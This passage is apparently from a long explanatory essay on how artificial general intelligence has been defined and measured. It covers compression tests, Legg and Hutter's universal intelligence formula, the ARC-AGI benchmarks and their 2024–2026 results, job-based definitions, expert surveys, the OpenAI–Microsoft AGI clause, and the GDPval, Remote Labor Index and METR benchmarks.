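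Language models can already do much of the written work. In 2024 Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted answers written by GPT-4 to take-home psychology exams under invented student names. The markers failed to notice 94% of the submissions, and gave them higher grades on average than those of real students. In 2025 two researchers at the University of Illinois put ChatGPT through the assignments and exams of an engineering course with as little human help as possible. It earned a B, with 82% against a class average of 85%. It did best on structured problems and worst on open-ended projects. Later models are considerably stronger, so these results probably understate what a model could do in 2026.

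In both experiments, people gave the models the questions and handed in the answers. A robot student would have to keep track of its own deadlines, work with classmates and use laboratory equipment. The Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted a humanoid robot called Xueba 01 to a four-year doctoral program in drama in 2025, but its admission shows only that the academy was willing to take part. In September 2026, the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with earlier proposals, including the coffee test and the robot student test. It noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed abilities.

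A degree would also be weaker evidence of learning than Goertzel could have expected in 2012. Human students begin without knowing most of the material, whereas a language model has probably been trained on the textbooks and many of the old exams before the first class. A fairer version would teach a model subjects missing from its training data and test it at the end of the degree on what it learned in the first year.

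## Can general intelligence be measured as the ability to learn new tasks?

Since the late 1990s, some researchers have defined intelligence as the ability to find new patterns or learn new tasks, so that a machine can't score well just by already knowing the material. They have also wanted to calculate a score instead of relying on a judge's opinion.

### Compression and the C-test

In *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (Dowe and Hajek, 1997), David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed that a machine should not only pass the Turing test but also have a compressed representation of the subject it discusses. They wanted to answer Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a man follows a rulebook without understanding the conversation. To compress information is to store it in less space by finding patterns in it. A string of a trillion zeros is easy to compress because a very short program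 can print it, but a long record of coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. Block's look-up machine would fail the added requirement because it stores every conversation separately. By considering how a machine stores what it knows, Dowe and Hájek accepted Block's point that behavior alone is not enough.

In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) proposed scoring machines by how well they compress text instead of by conversation. A program that predicts the next letter well can store a text in little space, because it needs to record only what it failed to predict. By 2007 the best programs needed about 1.5 bits for each letter of English, while people's guesses of the next letter implied about one bit. Some researchers doubted that a good compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. Language models have weakened that doubt,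 because they are trained to predict text, which is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind used a language model called Chinchilla to compress Wikipedia to about 0.7 bits per letter, not counting the size of the model itself. Chinchilla had trained on Wikipedia, so this is not a clean comparison with people.

Around the same time as Dowe and Hájek, José Hernández-Orallo developed the C-test, which consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests. An easy one is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g because it alternates between a sequence that goes backward through the alphabet and one that goes forward two letters at a time. The difficulty of each item is the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence, with an allowance for how long the program runs. The easy example has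 a difficulty of 9 and the harder one 12.

Any sequence can continue in more than one way. For example, 10 is the obvious number after 2, 4, 6, 8, but another formula gives those four numbers and then 58. People prefer 10 because its rule is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor. Hernández-Orallo used only sequences whose simplest rule was much simpler than any alternative, so the right answer did not depend on the examiner's taste.

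*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) reports that people's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their IQ scores. But other researchers then showed that specialized programs could do reasonably well on typical IQ questions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test measured at most a part of intelligence. The test also requires no action, so it can't show whether a machine can plan or explore.

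### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that covered action as well. Their 2007 paper, *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything from a coin-tossing game to a chess match. At each step it gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the example of a chimpanzee that sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the matching button. Nobody has to explain the task in words, so the same method works for animals and machines.

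Legg and Hutter's formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
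- Σ means adding up the results for all the environments.

The term 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of each environment, and it halves with every extra bit of complexity. The weights must differ because equal weights over infinitely many environments would not give a usable total. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they considered Occam's razor a part of intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that gets the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores 1/32, or 0.031. A generalist that gets half the reward in all three scores 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or 0.203, which is more than six times as much.

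Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it could only play chess, and they wanted this result. They argued that even a crude program that records which actions brought rewards would score higher.

However, a specialist that mastered only the simplest of the three environments would score 0.25 and beat the generalist. The full measure is also biased towards performance in simple environments. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, calculate that environments with programs shorter than eight bits get more than 99% of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet they barely affect the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects using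 Occam's razor to weight them.

The formula also has no threshold for human-level intelligence. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score, and thought a person might not do much better than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialized for human senses.

### Problems with calculating the score

No program can calculate K for every environment. If one could, a programmer could add a few lines that make it search for a string with a complexity of more than a billion bits and print the first one it finds. The whole program would be much shorter than a billion bits, but it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

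Researchers can still find an upper limit on an environment's complexity. If they have a 500-bit program for the environment, its complexity is at most 500 bits. To rule out a shorter program, they would have to run all the shorter ones, and some of those never stop.

Legg and Hutter replied that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test, and that testers could estimate the score from a sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype and used it to compare several simple learning programs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed an "anytime" test, which adjusts the difficulty to the subject and gives a rough score whenever the tester stops. According to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, early trials did not clearly show the huge difference between people and the AI programs of the time. The researchers suspected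 that human intelligence is adapted to a world full of other people, which randomly generated environments almost never contain.

K also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language for describing the environments. Chess takes a long program in most languages but a very short one in a language with a built-in command for chess. Changing the language changes each environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Legg and Hutter expected the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple. But ten extra bits of complexity make an environment count about a thousand times less.

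In the example with three environments, suppose that a different language gives the first environment a complexity of 5 and the third a complexity of 2. The generalist still scores 0.203, but the specialist now scores higher, at 0.25, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a suitable choice of reference machine can bring the score of any agent that a computer can run as close as you like to the maximum. The choice can also bring the score of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of the most intelligent possible agent, as close as you like to the minimum. Their reference machines give most of the weight to an environment that permanently withholds rewards from any agent that departs from a chosen pattern of behavior. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". No one would choose such a strange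 reference machine in practice, and simple, ordinary ones may still give sensible rankings. But researchers have no agreed way to identify a natural reference machine, and without one the formula does not give each agent a single score.

### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that benchmarks measured only skill, which developers can raise with training data or built-in knowledge without making a system more intelligent. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. The definition also takes into account how wide the range of tasks is and how much they differ from anything the system has met before. Suppose two people learn a card game equally well, but one has never played cards and takes an hour, while the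 other has played bridge for years and takes a week. By Chollet's definition, the beginner has shown more intelligence.

Legg and Hutter had rejected definitions that include efficiency in using computing resources. They pointed out that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But Chollet is mainly concerned with how efficiently a system uses experience, and Legg and Hutter's formula also favors fast learners, since a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning. The two definitions differ more clearly over prior knowledge, because the formula gives an agent full credit for any knowledge its builders put in, whereas Chollet takes that knowledge into account when judging how much the agent has learned.

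Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. In the second grid, the areas inside the loops are yellow. The solver has to work out that the area inside any closed loop turns yellow, regardless of the loops' size, shape or number.

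The puzzles control for experience because everyone sees the same few examples and each puzzle has a different rule. They limit the advantage of prior knowledge by relying only on ideas that nearly everybody has, such as objects and the difference between inside and outside. A high score should show that the solver learned the rules during the test.

### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

At first the puzzles were much harder for machines than for people, who take about 30 seconds on average to solve one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that the best of 913 teams in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. That team's program tried many combinations of hand-written operations until one fit the examples. Over the next few years, language models improved at most other tasks but still did poorly on the puzzles.

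Scores rose quickly in 2024. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the best contest score as 55.5%. The foundation's figure is 53.5% because it excludes the top team, which did not publish its code and so could not win the prize. The new method let a model train briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. That December, OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. Chollet put the cost at about $30 per puzzle for the low-computation setting and $3,000 for the high one, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

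Hernández-Orallo told Science News that the puzzles might only test how well a model recognizes images, and the computer scientist Ben Recht called them "so specific and weird". Aguilera Briones warns that a definition tied to one kind of puzzle may measure only talent for that kind of puzzle. These are good reasons not to equate a high score with AGI. But ARC-AGI-1 did detect a real change that many other tests missed, since reasoning models went on to do much better at mathematics and programming too.

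The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but a puzzle may combine several rules, and people take about five minutes on average. The best entry in that year's contest, which strictly limited computing power, scored 24%. Large commercial models did far better in 2026, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 89.2% by June and GPT-6 scoring 95.0% in September.

By then the puzzles no longer controlled well for experience. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions, repeating this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC or colors. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's standard color code. Gemini had clearly seen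 a lot of ARC material, though this doesn't prove that it had memorized any answers. High scores on the first two versions may therefore partly reflect skill that developers had produced through training, in the way Chollet described.

### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation changed the format completely for ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games, 110 of which are not public. The player sees a grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols, but first has to learn by experimenting what the keys do and what counts as winning.

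The score for each level depends on how many actions a machine takes compared with a fairly good human player. The human's count is divided by the machine's and the result is squared, so a machine that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. This penalizes a program that finds the solution by trying everything. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. Harder levels count for more in the total.

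*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation could include it if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

At launch, the best models all scored below 1%, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI investigated why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games, and blamed much of it on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls how much of the earlier game the model can see. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long.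 When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long records instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

### GPT-6 Astra's results

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. The model scored 99.9% with the other harness, which kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long records.

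Memory explains most of the gap. With the standard harness, Astra had to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its own notes at each move, and it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. When it could keep its earlier work, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, so extra reasoning made little difference.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one the benchmark supports. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which has the advantage of treating every company's models alike. But the higher score is the fairer comparison with people, because the human players could remember what they had just been thinking. The second harness also gave Astra no advice about the games. Outside help of that kind can produce misleading scores.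 A harness that researchers had designed around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

The standard harness is better for measuring progress because both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra were tested with it. Scores with this harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a very large improvement.

Astra learned the games with less trial and error than people did. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure, and acknowledged that Astra had overtaken them.

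People were still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers less than $18 a game, including a bonus for finishing. By Chollet's definition, cost matters less than how much experience Astra had before the test. Astra's training text probably included many descriptions of video games. The games' designers tried to make this knowledge useless by avoiding words, numbers, familiar symbols and the rules of existing games. They may have largely succeeded, but the score is based only on what happens during the game, so it can't show how much of Astra's advantage came from training.

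ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had warned in advance that a top score would not prove a system was AGI, and it did not join the executives who said at Astra's launch that AGI had arrived. The games all have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the foundation pointed out that the real world is more complex and open-ended. An engineer, for example, may have to decide which problem is worth solving, and may not know for years whether the decision was right. Learning unfamiliar games efficiently is therefore necessary but not sufficient for AGI under this definition.

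### Later results

Other companies' models have since caught up. The table shows some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, listed by date in 2026.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
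| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The scores for ARC-AGI-3 may come from either harness, so small differences between models mean little. The result for Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small is more informative. It solved nearly all the puzzles in the first version and most of those in the second, but made little progress in the games. Losing its reasoning between moves may explain part of this. Even so, a model can be very good at finding the rule behind a few examples and still be poor at exploring an unfamiliar situation.

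With scores this close to 100%, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer measure differences between the best models. The foundation is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. None of the three versions tests the long-term learning that Nilsson wanted from a "computer individual". As *PotARCin* (2026) notes, the skill in an ARC puzzle is the rule a solver infers from that puzzle's examples, which doesn't involve learning over a longer period. The ARC-AGI-3 games take longer, but the designers intended people to finish each one in about twenty minutes.

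## When did AGI come to mean doing people's jobs?

Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 are not jobs, and many people who ask about AGI want to know whether machines could do paid work. In 1997, Gubrud had already linked the term to replacing workers. Nils Nilsson's 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, according to a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

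### The employment test

Nilsson's fraction rises only if programs become more useful, whereas programs could fool more judges in the Turing test each year just by getting better at pretending. Deliberate mistakes can make a program seem more human to a judge, but an employer has no reason to care whether a bookkeeping program seems human.

Jobs also require abilities that a typed conversation can't test. In lecture slides from 2008, Nilsson presented the employment test alongside Turing's and listed sample jobs, including meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen 2005), published in the same issue as Nilsson's article, summarized the usual complaints that the Turing test was too behavioral, too focused on language, and not grounded in the physical world. The employment test addresses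 the last two complaints but not the first, since it too is based only on what a machine does.

Cohen found it paradoxical that critics who said Turing's test was leading researchers astray also wanted broader and harder tests. Nilsson's employment test is harder than Turing's. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from a research nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, calls it even more demanding than Goertzel's robot college student test. The employment test covers every occupation, while a student needs to master only one degree's worth of material.

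Nilsson preferred a single teachable system, but in a 1995 essay, *Eye on the Prize*, he had also expected general programs to use specialized ones as tools, much as people do. Current AI agents do this when they use a search engine or a spreadsheet.

The fraction of jobs is hard to calculate. If every occupation is weighted equally, automating the work of a few hundred specialists counts as much as automating the work of three million cashiers. What counts as "acceptably" also depends on the employer. Still, the test uses the right kind of evidence, because doing a job usually means handling whatever comes up, not only the tasks in the job description.

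### Tasks and occupations in expert surveys

Researchers also needed a definition of AGI to ask experts when it would arrive. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups, including some of the most cited researchers in AI. Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "AGI" and "human-level AI" and coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They received 170 replies to 549 invitations. The median estimates were a 10% chance that such a machine would exist by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

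Katja Grace and colleagues kept the term but defined it much more strictly in a 2016 survey of 352 researchers. Under their definition, machines had to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when it would be possible to build machines that could do any occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for that question was about 120 years away.

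The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. If machines can do everything a surgeon does, better and for less money, it is difficult to see what could delay the automation of surgery by 75 years. The questions were about what would be possible, not what hospitals or the law would allow.

The gap remained when the group surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. These dates were 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations than in the previous year's survey. Grace and colleagues said they didn't know what caused the gap, but that if the two questions describe the same event, the gap would be an effect of wording.

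One possible cause is the order of the questions. Respondents who were asked about occupations had to start by considering particular ones, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and naming a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind. They may also have thought of a job as more than a list of tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would soon read scans better. Programs became very good at reading scans, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Radiologists also choose which scan to order, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

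These surveys are now mainly useful as history. The 2016 respondents expected machines to write high-school essays as well as students by 2026, but chatbots were doing so three years earlier. The 2023 respondents had not yet seen models that can work for hours without help. The surveys still show that changing a single word in the question can move an expert forecast by about seventy years, so comparing two forecasts of "AGI" requires checking what the experts were asked.

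### The charter's definition

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's April 2018 charter became the best-known one based on work. The table compares it with the earlier definitions.

| Definition | Work the machine must do | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test, 2005 | The jobs people ordinarily do | Acceptably |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13 | Most professions | At least as well as a typical person |
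| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2016 | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans |

The charter requires "highly autonomous systems", which rules out a program that waits for instructions at each step. It doesn't specify how much supervision is too much, and people are supervised too. A junior lawyer may do excellent work that a partner checks line by line. Autonomy also depends partly on permission. If a company requires human approval for everything a very capable model does, perhaps because it doesn't trust the model, the model may fail this part of the definition even if it has all the ability required.

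Read literally, the plural "systems" also allows a large collection of narrow programs to count together as AGI, which is the route to automation that Nilsson argued against.

"Outperform" is a higher standard than Nilsson's "acceptably", since a machine that only matched human workers would not meet it. But the charter doesn't specify whether to compare quality, speed or cost. Suppose a machine translates a manual slightly worse than a professional would, for a thousandth of the price, and nearly every client chooses the machine. It has outperformed the translator commercially, but not in quality. Grace and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by requiring machines to be both better and cheaper.

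"Most economically valuable work" needs a date, because the work people are paid for changes. In 1800 about three-quarters of American workers were farmers or farm laborers. Machines now do most of what they did, and nobody takes this as a sign of general intelligence. People moved to other work, and food became a much smaller part of the economy. The same could happen with AI. As machines take over a kind of work, its price tends to fall, so the work that stays expensive will tend to be work machines do badly. If "economically valuable" means whatever people are paid for at the time, AI could keep improving for decades without meeting the definition. Fixing the list of jobs at 2018, when OpenAI wrote the charter, would solve this problem, but the charter doesn't do so.

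The phrase also leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, and gives little weight to work that few people are paid to do, such as proving theorems.

OpenAI has not always used this definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition concerns ability, so a system could meet it without being autonomous. Journalists have treated the two definitions as the same from the start. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), for example, quoted the charter's definition and explained that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that by April 2026 OpenAI was putting less emphasis on AGI, and found the company's new principles more concerned with the present.

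The definition's main strength is that it concerns jobs, which matter to everyone, whatever they think about minds. It also suited a company that would soon need investors.

### The contract with Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI said at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this condition through the companies' later statements. According to The Information, OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the condition in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

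The text of the 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news item from the trial, quotes the contract's definition of AGI. The definition repeats the charter's wording but changes "systems" to "a system". The singular makes it harder to meet the definition by adding up separate programs, though a lawyer could argue that a bundle of programs is one system.

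The charter's definition was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars. In 2023 the companies added a condition that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Information reported this in December 2024, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the condition as an addition to the charter's definition rather than a replacement, and notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

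Profit is easier to verify than intelligence, and the condition protected investors from losing their returns because of a disputed announcement. But profit is a poor proxy for general intelligence. Apple earned more than $100 billion in its 2025 financial year, mostly by selling phones, while a generally intelligent machine might earn much less if competitors had one too and prices fell. The contract also referred to the ability to generate profits rather than profits already earned, so the two sides could still have argued about what a system might earn.

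OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28 that, under the next version, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by the company. Fortune (2025) reported that the panel was part of the deal that turned OpenAI into a more conventional for-profit company and gave Microsoft a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion.

A good deal of money depended on the panel's verdict. OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also end with AGI, though it could keep using OpenAI's models and products, including any built after AGI, until 2032. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel's verdict or 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had reasons to declare AGI early and Microsoft had reasons to dispute it, so an independent panel made sense. But The Decoder pointed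 out in *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Such a panel could settle a dispute between the two companies, but the public would have learned little from its verdict about what the machine could do.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They dropped the trigger in an amended agreement on April 27. Microsoft says that under this agreement OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license through 2032. The license was previously exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder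 also reported that it had been removed.

AGI had a legal meaning for almost seven years, but OpenAI and Microsoft removed it before anyone had used it. When executives declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, their announcement no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

### How much paid work can AI do?

No one has run Nilsson's test or measured the share of all work that machines can do better than people. Three sets of results from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the question.

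*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to real employment. It collects 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. On average, a project took about 29 hours and paid about $630. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

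In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as files that wouldn't open or videos that were far too short. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, scored about 21%. This is very fast progress, but Fable still failed on more than half of the projects.

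The projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs. They are done entirely on a computer, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking with the client during the project or working in a team.

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, released in September 2025, covers more ordinary office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, engineers and real estate agents, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Other experts compared a model's answer with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the initial tests, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 83%.

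In the fall of 2025, the best AI systems matched professionals nearly half the time on the paid work in GDPval, but only about one time in forty on a test made up of freelance projects. Both tests were well made, but they covered different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks were shorter, taking people about seven hours on average, and mostly called for documents, slides and spreadsheets, which language models are good at producing. The freelance projects often required three-dimensional models, sound or video. Anyone who claims that AI can do a certain percentage of paid work should therefore name the sample, just as the surveys had to specify tasks or occupations.

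GDPval leaves out a different part of each job. The model gets one attempt at a task that somebody has already chosen and explained, with the relevant files attached. A real estate agent who writes a good brochure still has to find the seller, notice that the basement is damp and decide what to disclose. GDPval also scores a narrow loss and a disaster the same, although employers treat them differently. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, meaning they could have done serious harm in real use.

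METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to the model. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so the researchers fit a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the best horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

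Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so current models can do much longer pieces of work than a person could supervise step by step. This is good evidence that they meet the charter's "highly autonomous" criterion, at least in software. But a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. If a job required five such tasks in a row, with the same chance of success at each, a model would complete all five only about 3% of the time. METR's longest tasks also have answers that can be checked, whereas a company has no quick way to test whether it has hired the right manager.

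None of the three includes physical work, so even perfect scores would not show that a system could work as a cleaner or a roofer's helper, two of the jobs on Nilsson's list. OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations partly because most of their tasks can be done on a computer.

Responsibility for a whole job is harder to test than any single task. An accountant has to remember what a client said last spring, notice problems nobody asked about, and answer for the result if the tax office objects a year later. The Claude model that lost money running Anthropic's office store in 2025 had a very small job of this kind. A month in a store is poor evidence about other occupations or newer models, but it is closer to what Nilsson proposed than a large set of separate tasks.

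## Can AGI be a matter of degree?

An AI that does nine-tenths of an accountant's work and one that does none of it both fail Nilsson's test for that job. Any definition with a single threshold has this drawback, because it doesn't distinguish between systems below the threshold. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed scales instead. Sam Altman also stopped thinking of AGI as "a moment in time". In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American, he said that he and the interviewer would probably disagree even about the year it arrived.

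### Four tests in one condition

A question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), shows how a single threshold works in practice. It combines several older tests, all of which a typical college-educated person was supposed to find easy. One AI system must:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner contest's silver prize
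- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas
- reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, a college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

*Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (Blockchain.News, March 2026) reported a tally that the business professor Ethan Mollick had shared. According to the tally, GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the video game. But the question requires one system to pass all four tests, and GPT-3's 88% on the original schemas was just below the required score. It is also hard to show that training data drawn from much of the web includes fewer than ten SAT exams.

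*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one in which someone tries to make the machine fail. GPT-4.5's interrogators in San Diego mostly made small talk, so its success there doesn't show that it would pass when interrogators try to make it fail.

Since a system must pass every test, the date of "weakly general AI" depends on the test that takes longest. That could be the video game, although few people would say that exploring its last room makes a machine generally intelligent. In July 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was May 2027. By late October it had slipped to October 2027, and the question was still open. Over the longer term, however, forecasts for thresholds like this one have gone from about fifty years away to about five, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting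 and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind modeled their scale on the levels that engineers use for driving automation. Those levels let people discuss a partly self-driving car without arguing over whether it "really" drives itself. The performance levels in their scale apply to both narrow and general systems. The table gives their examples from 2023.

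| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
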